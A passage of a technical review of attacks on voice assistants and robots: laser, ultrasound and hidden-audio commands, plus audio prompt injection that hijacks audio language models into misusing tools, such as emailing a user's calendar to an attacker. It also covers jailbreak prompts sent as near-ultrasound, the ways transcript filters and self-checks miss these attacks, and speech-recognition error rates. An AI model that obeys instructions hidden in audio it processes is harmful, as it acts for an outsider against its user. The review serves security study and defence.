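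They tested 17 devices with four commands. A device counted as within range only if it transcribed all four correctly in three consecutive attempts, for a total of 12 correct transcripts. This test is demanding, because a device that transcribes 95% of commands correctly has only about a 54% chance of passing. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and has to know where it is on that model, but needs no knowledge of the recogniser.

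The often-quoted range of 110 m was the length of the corridor. Two devices, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus, responded at the far end to a beam no stronger than the US limit for consumer laser pointers. Three others had maximum ranges of 40 to 70 m with the same beam. With a beam 12 times as strong, 11 of the 17 devices responded at the end of a 50 m corridor, but the three phones had maximum ranges of only 5 to 10 m. The background noise was about 46 dB.

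Accuracy dropped sharply near the limit of the attack's range. A Google Home Mini transcribed 39 of 40 commands correctly at 20 m, 27 of 40 at 25 m and none at 27 m. At 25 m, it correctly transcribed the command to open a garage door in all ten attempts, but failed in all ten with the command to buy a laser pointer. Testing only one of these commands would have given a misleading success rate of 100% or 0% at that distance.

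In the corridor, the target stood on a tripod with its microphone facing the beam. A more realistic test used a Google Home standing upright by a fourth-floor window. The researchers aimed from a bell tower 75 m away, at night and in wind that made the beam wobble. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, which had blocked Roy and colleagues' ultrasound.

The laser distances count transcripts, not actions. A device could pass the garage-door test with no garage door connected to it. In separate tests, Sugawara and colleagues connected real products to the assistants and found that what happened next depended on the product:

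- A smart lock asked for a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. A program that spoke one code after another could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 36 hours.
- A Tesla unlocked its doors by voice without asking for a PIN, but would not start unless the key was nearby.
- A Ford had a PIN for unlocking the doors and starting the engine, again with no limit on guesses. Its engine stopped as soon as anyone shifted out of "Park".

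The protection on the two cars' engines did not depend on the microphone or the recogniser, so an attacker could have a command transcribed perfectly and still be unable to drive the car away.

Sugawara and colleagues also found large gaps in how the devices checked voices. Phones and tablets from Apple and Google checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word. The smart speakers refused purchases from voices they did not recognise, but let the same voices unlock doors.

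### Commands hidden in music and noise

Researchers have to test ultrasound and laser attacks on real devices, but they can test adversarial audio by giving a recogniser a file. This is quicker, but it doesn't show whether the attack works when the audio is played aloud in a room, where it often fails.

The earlier *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) distorted speech until people could no longer understand it but a recogniser could still transcribe it. Song and Mittal describe one version for attackers who don't know how the recogniser works and a more powerful one for those who do. With either version, people nearby would hear a strange noise, even if they did not realise it was a command.

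Carlini and Wagner's adversarial audio was much harder to notice but worked only when given to the recogniser directly as a file, and Qin and colleagues tested theirs only in simulated rooms. *CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in songs and was meant to work through loudspeakers as well as from files. An attacker could spread such a song through online videos. Xia and colleagues point out that the hidden command adds audible noise to the music, and that the attack needs the song as cover, so it cannot work in silence. None of these experiments shows a hidden command that is both unnoticeable and reliable in a real room.

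More recent work has attacked Whisper, the recogniser in the Japanese household robot. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes 2024 research that computed a short sound to place before any recording. The sound makes Whisper behave as if the speech had already ended, so the transcript is empty. For the medium-sized version, 0.64 seconds of sound was enough, but the success rate was lower for larger versions. A related attack made Whisper perform a different task from the one it was given.

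This kind of sound is more practical than Carlini and Wagner's because it does not depend on what the person says, so an attacker with a copy of Whisper could compute it once and use it against many utterances. But the attack adds the sound to the start of a digital recording, and success there doesn't show that the sound would still work when played across a room. The same caution applies to the large increase in Whisper's word error rate that Liao and colleagues reported in 2026.

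Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BarrierBypass*, doubt that hidden commands matter much in practice. They describe the commands as generally inaccurate and sensitive to noise, and cite Abdullah and colleagues' finding that many do not work in realistic conditions. They suggest that these weaknesses are why manufacturers have not built defences. This criticism fits adversarial audio better than ultrasound or lasers, which have worked on many commercial devices without requiring the attacker to know anything about their recognisers.

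### Plain speech through doors and windows

Walker and colleagues tested a simpler method, which is to play an ordinary spoken command from the other side of a door, window or wall. This suits a burglar when nobody is home, because the command doesn't need to be hidden.

The researchers tested an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini with 12 voices (six synthetic and six recorded from people), three volumes and ten combinations of barrier and distance. They made ten attempts at each setting, or 7,200 in total. The command was a single word that told the device to disarm an alarm. They used a real interior door and double-glazed window, but simulated the walls with panels in a soundproof box.

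No command got through any of the barriers at 65 dB, the level of normal conversation. At 85 dB, which is very loud speech, the door was the weakest barrier, probably because of the gap beneath it. Synthetic voices succeeded in 87% of attempts when the Echo Dot was 10 cm behind the door, 68% at 2 m and 28% at 4 m. Recordings of people succeeded in 85% of attempts at 10 cm, 3% at 2 m and none at 4 m. Commands worked through the window only when the device was 10 cm from the glass, where synthetic voices averaged 28% and human voices no more than 5%.

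The higher figures that the paper emphasises, such as 100% through a door at 2 m and 80% at 4 m, are for the voice that worked best on each device. An attacker could find such a voice by buying the same model and testing voices on it at home, so the figures are fair for a prepared attacker. The averages are a better guide to what a neighbour would achieve by shouting.

Speaker recognition offered little protection here either. An Echo Dot and a Google Home both accepted commands from unfamiliar voices. When Walker and colleagues cloned an enrolled user's voice and played it through the door, both devices identified it as that user in every attempt.

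An attacker outside a closed room could command a voice assistant inside by speaking loudly, which Roy and colleagues' 61 ultrasonic loudspeakers could not do. Inaudible commands have an advantage mainly when someone is close enough to hear a spoken one.

### How to read the distances

The experiments used very different standards for what counts as within range:

| Experiment | Distance | Background noise | Result at that distance |
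|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: ultrasound | 1.75 m (iPhone 4s) | About 55 dB | Every word of the command transcribed |
| Song and Mittal: ultrasound | 3 m (phone), 2 m (Echo) | Closed meeting room | 50 of 50 attempts, 40 of 50 attempts |
| Roy and colleagues: ultrasound from 61 loudspeakers | 7.3 m on average | Household and office sounds | Wake word worked in half of attempts |
| Liu and colleagues: ultrasound through a table | 1.58 m (wood) | Not specified for this test | Half of commands carried out |
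| Sugawara and colleagues: laser | 110 m (two smart speakers) | About 46 dB | Four commands transcribed three times in a row |
| Walker and colleagues: speech through a door | 4 m | Not specified | 80% of attempts with the best voice |

A device that gets each command right half the time is within range by the standard used for the 61 loudspeakers, but it would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing the laser test, which requires 12 correct transcripts in a row. The gap between 7.3 and 110 m therefore understates the laser's advantage in a clear line of sight.

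Many of the success rates rest on only ten attempts. A device that carries out a command 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so a reported 100% may hide a noticeable failure rate. In their survey of signal attacks on sensors, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen made the broader criticism that researchers had mostly recorded whether an attack succeeded, without measuring how closely the injected signal matched the intended one. Up to 2019, all openly reported attacks had taken place in laboratories.

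The researchers chose positions that helped the attack. Zhang and colleagues turned each device towards the loudspeaker and tested whichever of its microphones responded best. Walker and colleagues lined up their loudspeaker directly with the device behind the barrier. These arrangements are reasonable for finding out whether an attack is possible, but they don't show how often it would work on a device left at an angle or carried around. Most of the rooms were also quiet, and noise can greatly reduce success, as the 30% success rate in street noise shows.

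The equipment's age also limits these findings. The smart speakers in these experiments and the devices in the laser tests all date from 2019 or earlier. Only the attack through a table included phones from 2024. A newer recogniser would not by itself remove a weakness in the microphone, and one that handles distorted speech better might accept more ultrasonic commands. But manufacturers may have changed the microphones or added checks since 2019, so the older results don't show whether a smart speaker on sale today would respond.

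The commands were also short, and the researchers chose them in advance. Instructions to a robot are often longer, so the recogniser has more chances to make a mistake. If each word were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the Apple Watch's 30% success rate for four words in street noise would correspond to about 9% for eight words. But an attacker may not need every word. Zhang and colleagues note that a device might switch to airplane mode after recognising little more than the word "airplane". In most of these experiments, the researchers counted an imperfect transcript as a failure, so the results do not measure how often a longer command with a few wrong words would still have produced the action the attacker wanted.

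## Laboratory attacks on language models that take audio directly

Because an audio-native model works from the sound itself, an attacker can aim at the model's behaviour instead of at a particular transcript. The attacker picks a target response r, such as a tool call, and looks for a change δ to a recording x that makes the model M produce it:

minimise over δ: average over u of ℓ(M(x + δ, u), r), while keeping δ hard to notice

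Here ℓ is the same kind of loss as before, and u is the user's request to the model. The attacker can't know the request in advance, so they average over a sample of likely ones, much as other attackers average over rooms. The formula doesn't require the recording to contain a command. In principle, instrumental music could make a robot's model call the routine that opens the left gripper.

Four teams have tested attacks on language models that take audio directly. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) tested computed sounds played over the air. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken prompts sent as near-ultrasound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues,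 2026) tested whether altered audio files made the models misuse tools. The teams defined success so differently that their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

| Attack | Played in a room? | Attacker's access to the model | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Song and colleagues: sound added after a user's request | Yes, in some tests | Full for some models, none for others | A reply of the kind the attacker wanted |
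| Sadasivan and colleagues: background noise | Yes, in some tests | Full | The exact target phrase in the model's text output |
| Ling and colleagues: near-ultrasonic prompts | Yes | None | Another model's rating of how far the answer met a harmful request |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues: altered recordings | No | Full access to the model or to a published relative | A correct tool call, or other models' verdict that the reply showed the intended behaviour |

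### Tool calls from altered recordings

Chen, Wang and colleagues studied attacks through recordings that a user asks an assistant to process, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The attacker has altered the recording but cannot see or change the user's request. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else.

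The altered recording makes the model start its reply with text the attacker chose. A language model generates each word partly from the words it has already generated, so it then tends to continue as though the user had asked for the action. This is harder to do for requests the attacker has not seen. In failed attempts, the model's attention (the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word) had shifted from the recording to the request. The researchers therefore favoured changes that drew attention back to the recording. On one model, audio computed for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the attacker's aim. Averaging over many requests when computing the audio raised the rate above 77% for every aim.

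They disguised the changes as a slight echo, which is less noticeable than added hiss. However, they did not run a listening test. Their evidence that the attack is hard to notice comes from computed measures that compare the altered audio with an echoing copy of the original, not the original itself.

The main experiment covered 13 models with two to nine billion parameters. For each model, the team set ten target replies, such as a refusal to help or a link to a fake website, and tried each on 100 new requests. On average, 84% to 94% of attempts produced the target reply, depending on the type of reply. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. It converts sound into only 1,000 different codes, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, so an attacker has fewer ways to adjust the input.

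Three of the models could use tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. An attempt counted only if the model called the tool, wrote the call in a valid form and supplied the right details, so the success rate is the product of three shares. One target was to look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. On this task Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored

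0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

The first factor accounts for most of the loss, because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The other two models scored 0.83 and 0.95. Across all the tool tasks, the average for the three models ranged from 79% to 96%.

The team then uploaded altered audio to three commercial services. The attack caused tool misuse in 58% of attempts on a Microsoft service, and in 65% and 41% of attempts on two Mistral services. These figures overstate the attack's success, because the team sent only audio that had already worked on a published model. For the Microsoft service and the first Mistral service, that model was a published version of the one the service used. The 41% came from a larger Mistral model that has the same audio component as the published one but a different language model. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack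 still transfers poorly between unrelated models, so a robot would be harder to attack this way if no model related to its own had been published.

The attack was also less effective in long recordings. With 15 seconds of audio altered, the success rate on one model fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89%. In this test, the attack only had to make the model claim that it could not hear anything, which is simpler than making it call a tool.

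### From the file to the room

Uploading an audio file avoids the changes that a room makes to a sound. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the effect of this on Qwen2-Audio, a published model from Alibaba. They computed noises that made it output one of three phrases, including an order to delete the user's calendar events. The noises worked in every attempt when supplied as files, but the success rate was zero when the researchers played a noise through a laptop's speaker and recorded it on a phone.

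They then recomputed the noise to survive various kinds of damage. Allowing for shifts in time and added background noise made no difference. Allowing for the loss of random frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and combining this with added noise raised it to 100%.

The 100% success rate comes from ten runs of the model with different random seeds, so it measures how consistently the model responded, not how well the sound would survive in different rooms. The paper gives no distance or noise level for the test. A run counted as a success if the phrase appeared in the model's output, because the test had no calendar for the model to act on. Changing the recorded noise's sampling rate by 20% in either direction or compressing it with a neural network stopped it from working, though an attacker who expected these changes could probably prepare for them. In the version published in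 2026, Sadasivan and colleagues name the need for full access to the model as a main limitation.

A different noise made the model worse at transcribing other people's speech. In audio files, it raised the word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. It also disrupted transcription when the laptop played it alongside recorded speech.

Chen, Song and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker waits for a user to finish speaking to the model and then plays a short sound, without knowing what the user said. To make the sound work when played aloud, they averaged over many room responses. Over the air, the model gave the kind of reply the attacker wanted in 70% of attempts, compared with 88% when the attacker controlled the whole request. They also tried sounds computed on other models against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose internals they could not see.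 Sounds added after a user's request succeeded in 13% to 34% of attempts.

The added sound can be as short as half a second. By the researchers' figures, the user would wait about 0.9 to 2 seconds for a reply, roughly the longest delay they expect people to accept without suspicion.

This timing could defeat some forms of speaker verification. If a robot checks the voice only at the start of a command, the owner's voice will pass the check, and the attacker's sound will reach the model in the same recording. Chen, Song and colleagues raise this possibility for humanoid robots that only authorised users can wake, but they did not test such a robot.

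### Long prompts that people cannot hear

Earlier ultrasonic attacks mostly carried short commands. Ling and colleagues sent much longer prompts, designed to fit within the roughly one-minute limit of many voice services. They measured how several microphones distort near-ultrasound, then shaped the signal in advance so that the distortion would produce clear speech. In the standard test, a loudspeaker stood 1 m from an iPhone in a quiet room.

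Most of the targets were cascaded systems, in which a transcription service turned the recording into text for a language model. Only GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo took the audio directly. The prompts contained 50 harmful requests worded to get past the models' refusals, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 1. GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 for not refusing and 0.81 for giving a specific and convincing answer. Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored 0.58 and 0.50 on the same measures. These scores depend on how readily each model refuses as well as how clearly it received the sound. None of the tests involved a tool or a physical action.

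The word error rates are more informative about the sound itself. With office, park, restaurant or street noise at 50 or 60 dB, between 2.1% and 4.3% of the words were wrong. If errors were independent, an eight-word command would arrive intact about 70% to 84% of the time. The corresponding estimate for the Apple Watch in 2017 was 9%, although the street noise in that test was much louder. Distance also had little effect. Moving the loudspeaker from 1 m to 4 m away lowered the non-refusal score of Grok-4, which received transcripts, only from 0.78 to 0.76.

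In a listening test, 32 people tried to distinguish background recordings containing a hidden prompt from the same recordings without one. They were right 48% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The youngest participant was 21, so the result may not apply to children, who can hear higher frequencies.

An audio-native design gives no protection against this kind of attack, because the conversion to speech happens in the microphone.

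### What a side transcript leaves out

For an audio-native model, a transcript filter can check only the transcript from a separate recogniser. This may work against near-ultrasound attacks, because the recording then contains speech that the recogniser can transcribe. It is much less promising against sound that an attacker has computed for the model, because that computation does nothing to make a different recogniser output the same command. If an attacker alters a meeting recording to make the model send an email, the separate transcript will probably still show what people said at the meeting.

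Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test a side transcript, but their altered speech remained intelligible by a standard computed measure. The audio model and the system that produces the side transcript may share some weaknesses. For example, Qwen2-Audio's audio component is based on Whisper, so noise aimed at one might also disturb the other. But the side transcript might then be garbled and not contain the command the filter is supposed to catch.

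Chen, Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They hid their attacks in music, sound effects, harmless speech or speech that a recogniser could not transcribe correctly, and report that these sounds got past text-based filters. They also found Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, ineffective when the sound followed an ordinary user's request.

A side transcript can omit important sounds even without an attacker. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 scenarios, nearly all designed so that the words stay the same while the sound changes what a voice agent should do. In one, a ship asks for a radio check while someone faintly calls mayday in the background. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events, any of which an audio-native model might respond to. If a bystander tells a robot to open its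 gripper while the owner is talking, the filter may therefore receive only the owner's words.

Checking the tool call avoids this problem, because the call specifies the model's next action, whatever sound led to it. The rules on the wheelchair-mounted arm work this way. But the call doesn't show whether the owner asked for the action. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had a model compare its own reply with the user's request, the model detected only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies.

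### Would the model notice a suspicious voice?

An audio-native model receives the speaker's voice as well as the words, so it could in principle react when the tone conflicts with what is said. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested this on four commercial systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In simulated phone calls, a crying caller told an emergency dispatcher that everything was fine, a frightened customer approved an $8,400 bank transfer, and a sarcastic caller agreed to volunteer. Each system handled each scenario five times, and in 59 of the 60 calls the system did what the words suggested.

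Three of the four systems could usually recognise the emotion when asked about it directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus identified it in all 20 tests of each emotional recording and never reported it in the neutral version. It still approved the frightened customer's transfer every time.

Instructions helped in only one of the three situations. When the researchers told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested a problem, the systems escalated 15 of 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice. But they kept the line open for only 1 of 20 crying callers and turned down only 1 of 20 people who volunteered sarcastically. With a milder instruction to pay attention to the voice, GPT Realtime 2 escalated 3 of 5 frightened transfer requests and 3 of 5 calm ones, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

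Mangla's larger study, from September 2026, judged 28 systems by their tool calls and found somewhat better results. When the sound called for a protective action, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a pipeline that worked from a transcript. Mangla could also test 23 of the systems on text. Of these, 11 clearly used the audio, but only one of the seven live voice agents among the 23 did. The benefit came almost entirely from scenarios whose instructions stated what to do about the sound. A developer who wants a robot to respond to an unfamiliar voice should therefore put that rule in its instructions, though the robot may still not follow it.

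Neither study tested whether a model would notice an intruder giving orders, but one result from Bartelds and colleagues is discouraging. They had adult voices read lines written for a small child and asked the systems to estimate the speaker's age from the voice alone. GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age in 40 runs, although human listeners put the speakers between 40 and 85. If the words can outweigh such an obvious feature of the voice, an intruder who phrases orders as the owner does may also go unnoticed.

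Computed sounds may not contain a suspicious voice at all, and they work directly on a model's calculations, so a model that ignores tone of voice can still be vulnerable to them. Warnings do little against these sounds. When Chen, Wang and colleagues added a description and an example of the attack to a model's instructions, the success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour, including tool misuse. Qwen2-Audio still produced the attacker's phrase in every attempt after Sadasivan and colleagues told it to ignore background noise.

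A separate detector that reports suspicious voices to the model in text may work better. When Mangla gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a written note that a second voice was present, the model chose the right action in 97% of those calls. The notes came from the scenario designs and were always correct, so a real detector would do worse. A robot could still run speaker verification separately and give its planner the result, along with a rule for handling unknown speakers.

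## Measurements of plain misrecognition

A robot that can reliably identify its owner's voice may still get the owner's words wrong. How dangerous this is depends on how often each kind of error occurs and what the robot does as a result:

unsafe actions per command = sum over kinds of error of (errors of that kind per command × share of them that lead to an unsafe action)

Researchers measure how often recognisers make errors by running them on recordings of real people. To measure how errors affect a robot's plan, they usually introduce errors into correct transcripts and give them to a language model. These simulated errors can show what a missing "not" does to a plan, but not how often a recogniser drops the word.

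### How often recognisers get recorded speech wrong

Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four recognisers that a robot builder might choose: the large version of Whisper, a variant called CrisperWhisper, and Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. They used eight public collections of recorded speech. The table gives the lowest and highest word error rates among the four on each collection.

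| Recorded speech | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| People with many first languages reading one English paragraph | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Volunteers reading sentences from Wikipedia and classic books | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| TED talks | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Nigerian English with many names of people and places | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Non-native speakers reading aloud and telling stories | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| People with cerebral palsy or ALS (a disease that weakens the muscles), and comparison speakers | 25.9% | 31.9% |
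| People with dementia, and comparison speakers, telling stories and doing memory tasks | 32.9% | 57.8% |
| Children with a cleft lip and palate saying syllables, words and sentences | 169.7% | 667.7% |

The figures for the volunteers overstate the recognisers' accuracy, because three of the four recognisers had that collection in their training data. The 9.1% figure is for Whisper, the only one that did not.

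None of the recorded speakers were giving orders to a robot. Most of the good results come from fluent adults reading prepared text, whereas commands are short and improvised. The children's recordings produced by far the worst results, and they are more like commands in that they include many single words. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues recommend Parakeet or Canary for robots, but Parakeet had the lowest error rate on the children's recordings and Canary the highest. Parakeet therefore looks like the better choice for a robot that takes short orders.

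Speech recognisers can get names wrong even in ordinary adult speech. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked people in the United States to say US street names and ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. The average transcription error rate was 44%, although such systems have low word error rates on standard tests. Many street names are rare words, and a street name spoken on its own gives a recogniser little context for choosing between interpretations. A delivery robot would face this problem, and a household robot might have similar trouble with the names of people, pets or medicines.

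*Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024) describes a pilot study in which people talked to Haru, a tabletop robot that uses a language model to hold conversations. Speech recognition caused errors in 95 of 396 turns (24%), though the participants were non-native English speakers, so the rate might be lower in another group. The language model mostly stayed on topic, and a statistical test found no significant link between errors in its input and errors in its replies. An approximate understanding is often enough for a chat, but a robot fetching something has to get the right object, and a fluent reply can hide the fact that it has the wrong one.

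Researchers can't measure misrecognition just by counting wrong movements, because a robot can act wrongly even when the recogniser has made no mistake. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a case in which the user of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, complained, "No, this explanation is of no use." The robot's language model generated a question about whether the user meant moving one metre left, and a second model turned this question into a command to walk. The paper classifies the case as a misinterpretation of what the user wanted. Another robot, the AgiBot X2, performed a hug after its user asked whether it could imagine a soft embrace, and a better recogniser would not have prevented this.

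### Unequal error rates between speakers

A recogniser's average error rate can hide large differences between speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) compares five recognisers on 100 recordings from each speaker. Whisper's average error rate was 1.6% for two speakers whose first language was Hindi, but 8.2% for one whose first language was Arabic. If these rates applied to each word independently, a six-word command would contain a mistake about 9% of the time for the Hindi speakers and 40% for the Arabic speaker.

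The true shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in a few sentences. For the Arabic speaker, the standard deviation across recordings was about twice the average error rate, as one would expect if most sentences were transcribed correctly and a few very badly. The owner of such a robot might come to trust it after a run of good transcripts and be unprepared for a bad one.

First language explains only part of the difference. Whisper's error rates ranged from 3.1% to 8.2% among the four Arabic speakers, while the averages for the Arabic and Chinese groups were close, at 4.7% and 5.3%. The error rate also depended on the recogniser, ranging from 7.9% with AssemblyAI to 13.6% with Rev AI for the speaker with the highest error rate. A manufacturer therefore can't conclude that a robot will work for someone just because it works for other people with the same accent. Testing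 the robot with its intended user would be more informative.

The gap is much wider for people with speech impairments. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues report word error rates for impaired speakers that range from 86% to 258% when averaged over three collections of recordings. The children with a cleft lip and palate account for most of this error. If the average weights each collection equally, excluding the children leaves a range of about 44% to 60% for the adults with dementia, cerebral palsy or ALS. These adults are among the people most likely to need a robot's help at home, and at such error rates a robot would get many of their orders wrong.

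Zhou and colleagues also calculated how far from the intended place each misrecognised street name would send someone. The recognisers made errors for every group of speakers, but the resulting distances were twice as large for people whose primary language was not English.

The researchers also reduced the problem by training recognisers on fewer than 1,000 samples of street names, which they generated with speech software in varied pronunciations. For people whose primary language was not English, accuracy on street names rose by nearly 60% relative to the original models. If a recogniser had been getting half the names right, a gain of that size would bring it to about 80%. The method might suit a household robot well, because the owner could list the limited number of people, rooms and objects in the home in advance. It would probably help less with impaired speech, where the difficulty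 is not confined to a few unusual names.

Asking the speaker to repeat an order is another option, but it mostly burdens the people who already have the most trouble being understood. The answer can also go wrong, as several examples in *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) show.

### Text that nobody spoke

Canary's word error rate on the children's recordings could reach 667.7% because the measure counts inserted words. Substituted and deleted words can't outnumber the words spoken, so together they contribute at most 100%, and insertions account for the rest. Canary therefore added at least 5.7 words for every word spoken, and even Parakeet added at least 0.7. Researchers call invented text of this kind hallucination.

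Recognisers such as Whisper build a transcript piece by piece, and each new piece depends partly on the text so far. If the sound gives little guidance, the recogniser may add whatever text is likely to come next. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that invented text caused most of the highest error rates, especially with single words and disordered speech. The recognisers also sometimes used the wrong language, most often Arabic or Korean, and produced random characters. Parakeet seemed less prone to this. The researchers think this is because it builds its output from single characters instead of longer fragments of words, but they did not test this explanation.

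An average of 5.7 extra words could mean that Canary added a few words to most recordings or hundreds to a few. The difference is important for safety. A robot can easily reject a page of text from a one-second recording, or a Korean transcript in a home where nobody speaks Korean, but not a short, grammatical order in the owner's language. Judging the danger would require knowing how often the invented text is something the robot could carry out.

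*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) reports that, in a test called WildASR, transcripts of recordings that were clipped or cut short contained words nobody had spoken. A voice activity detector that cuts off part of a command might therefore do more harm than removing a word, because the recogniser might put something else in its place.

These measurements all use recordings of somebody speaking, but a household robot's microphone may be on all day. Word error rate is undefined when nobody speaks, because it divides by the number of words spoken. A more useful measure would be the number of commands the recognizer outputs per hour when nobody has given one, with the television, the dishwasher and other ordinary household sounds in the background.

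### Why word error rate is a poor measure of safety

Word error rate counts many differences that don't affect meaning. *ASR in German* (2022) sorted the errors of several German recognisers by type. About 27% of the classified errors came from faulty reference transcripts, outdated spellings or mostly trivial differences in word boundaries. Just under a fifth involved names, foreign words and English borrowings, and these ranged from harmless spelling variants to unintelligible text.

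The larger problem is that word error rate gives every word the same weight. Suppose two recognisers each transcribe 1,000 commands. The first makes 100 errors, all in function words, and the second makes 20, all in negations. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 2.9 percentage points for an edited function word and 25.7 for an edited negation. Going by those figures, the first recogniser would cause about three wrong actions and the second about five, even though the second's word error rate is one-fifth as high.

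Real recognisers make a mixture of errors, so the contrast would rarely be this stark. Word error rate is still useful for ruling out a recogniser that gets a third of a person's words wrong. But it is a poor basis for choosing between two recognisers with rates of 4% and 5%, because the extra errors could easily be in words that don't matter. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2026), in *WER is Unaware*, similarly question the heavy reliance on word error rate in evaluating recognisers for conversations with patients, where an error can distort the clinical meaning.

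### Errors that matter for a household robot

Sorting errors by how they change the command is more useful for a robot. The examples below are invented. "Wrongly passes" means a transcript filter lets through a command it should have stopped, or one that nobody gave. "Wrongly blocks" means the filter stops a reasonable command.

| Kind of error | What the person says | Transcript | Likely effect on a transcript filter |
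|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | "Don't let the dog out" | "Let the dog out" | Wrongly passes |
| Swapped object | "Give the baby the peach" | "Give the baby the bleach" | Wrongly blocks |
| Swapped place or number | "Warm the bottle for fifteen seconds" | "Warm the bottle for fifty seconds" | Wrongly passes |
| Invented command | Nothing; the dishwasher is running | "Open the window" | Wrongly passes |
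| Harmful word replaced by a harmless one | "Give the baby the bleach" | "Give the baby the peach" | Wrongly passes |

Some transcription errors do not affect whether the filter blocks a command. If someone says "put the fork in the toaster" and the transcript has "knife" instead of "fork", a good filter should block the order either way.

The filter sometimes stops a command that has lost its negation, because the owner may have been warning the robot about something dangerous. If "Don't leave the iron on the carpet" becomes "leave the iron on the carpet", the filter might well refuse the command, which would puzzle the owner but prevent damage.

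The swapped object in the table causes a false alarm, since the owner asked for something harmless. In a cascaded system the false alarm is helpful, because the planner receives the same transcript and might otherwise have sent the robot to fetch the bleach. Most swaps are less obvious. If the recognizer transcribes "throw out the old meal" as "throw out the old mail", nothing in the transcript would trigger the filter, and the robot may destroy letters the owner wanted to keep.

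Misheard numbers are hard to detect because a wrong number is often as plausible as the right one. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* gives the hypothetical example of a package for fifteen Oak Street that goes to number fifty. A filter could set limits on times, temperatures and distances, but these would catch only extreme values. A two-minute limit on warming a baby's bottle would stop an order for fifteen minutes but allow one for fifty seconds.

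When a speech recognizer invents a command, the error is hard to detect from the text but may be easy to detect from a camera view of an empty room or from audio that contains no speech. An audio filter designed to catch intruders could therefore also stop some invented commands.

When speech recognition transcribes "bleach" as "peach", the effect depends on the robot's design. In a cascaded system, the planner also receives "peach", so the robot harmlessly brings a peach. An audio-native model works from the sound and may correctly register "bleach", while a filter that checks a separate transcript receives "peach" and approves the harmful command.

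Recognisers may have more trouble with certain kinds of harmful speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures Whisper's word error rate on unsafe lines from computer-generated dialogues read aloud by speech software. Both the large version and the much smaller base version made noticeably more errors on lines about self-harm than on most other unsafe content. The base version had a higher error rate throughout, in some cases nearly three times that of the large version. The speech software had caused very few errors in safe dialogues, so the paper suggests that the content itself is harder to recognise.

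The speech was synthetic, so the rates may differ for people in distress, who may cry or mumble. A higher error rate also doesn't show that harmful words turned into harmless ones, since the errors may have been in other words in the same lines. The finding is still a concern for care robots. If someone tells a robot that they want to hurt themselves and then asks it to bring their tablets, the request would look routine if the recogniser missed the first part. Even a cascaded system could do harm here, because the danger lies in the reason for the request rather than in the object requested.

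### Simulated errors on robot safety tests

In *When Robots Mishear Us*, Jia and Lemon (2026) examined how speech recognition errors affect the safety of language models that control robots. They applied simulated errors to instructions from two existing safety tests. SafeAgentBench (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether robot planners go along with hazardous tasks, and POEX tests whether harmful instructions lead to plans that a robot can execute.

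SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks covering 10 kinds of hazard, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The danger is explicit in some tasks, such as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. Other tasks describe the danger more abstractly or include a risky step in a longer job.

Jia and Lemon found that recognition errors can lead models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors kept the structure of the instruction's meaning but made it ambiguous in a harmful way. Others made the model less likely to refuse, so it produced an unsafe plan. This is probably because a misspelt or altered word no longer looks dangerous, while the planner can still work out what to do from the rest of the sentence. The industrial robot that wrote correct code from "twotwenty" worked around a damaged transcript in the same way, and this ability becomes a problem when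 the instruction is harmful.

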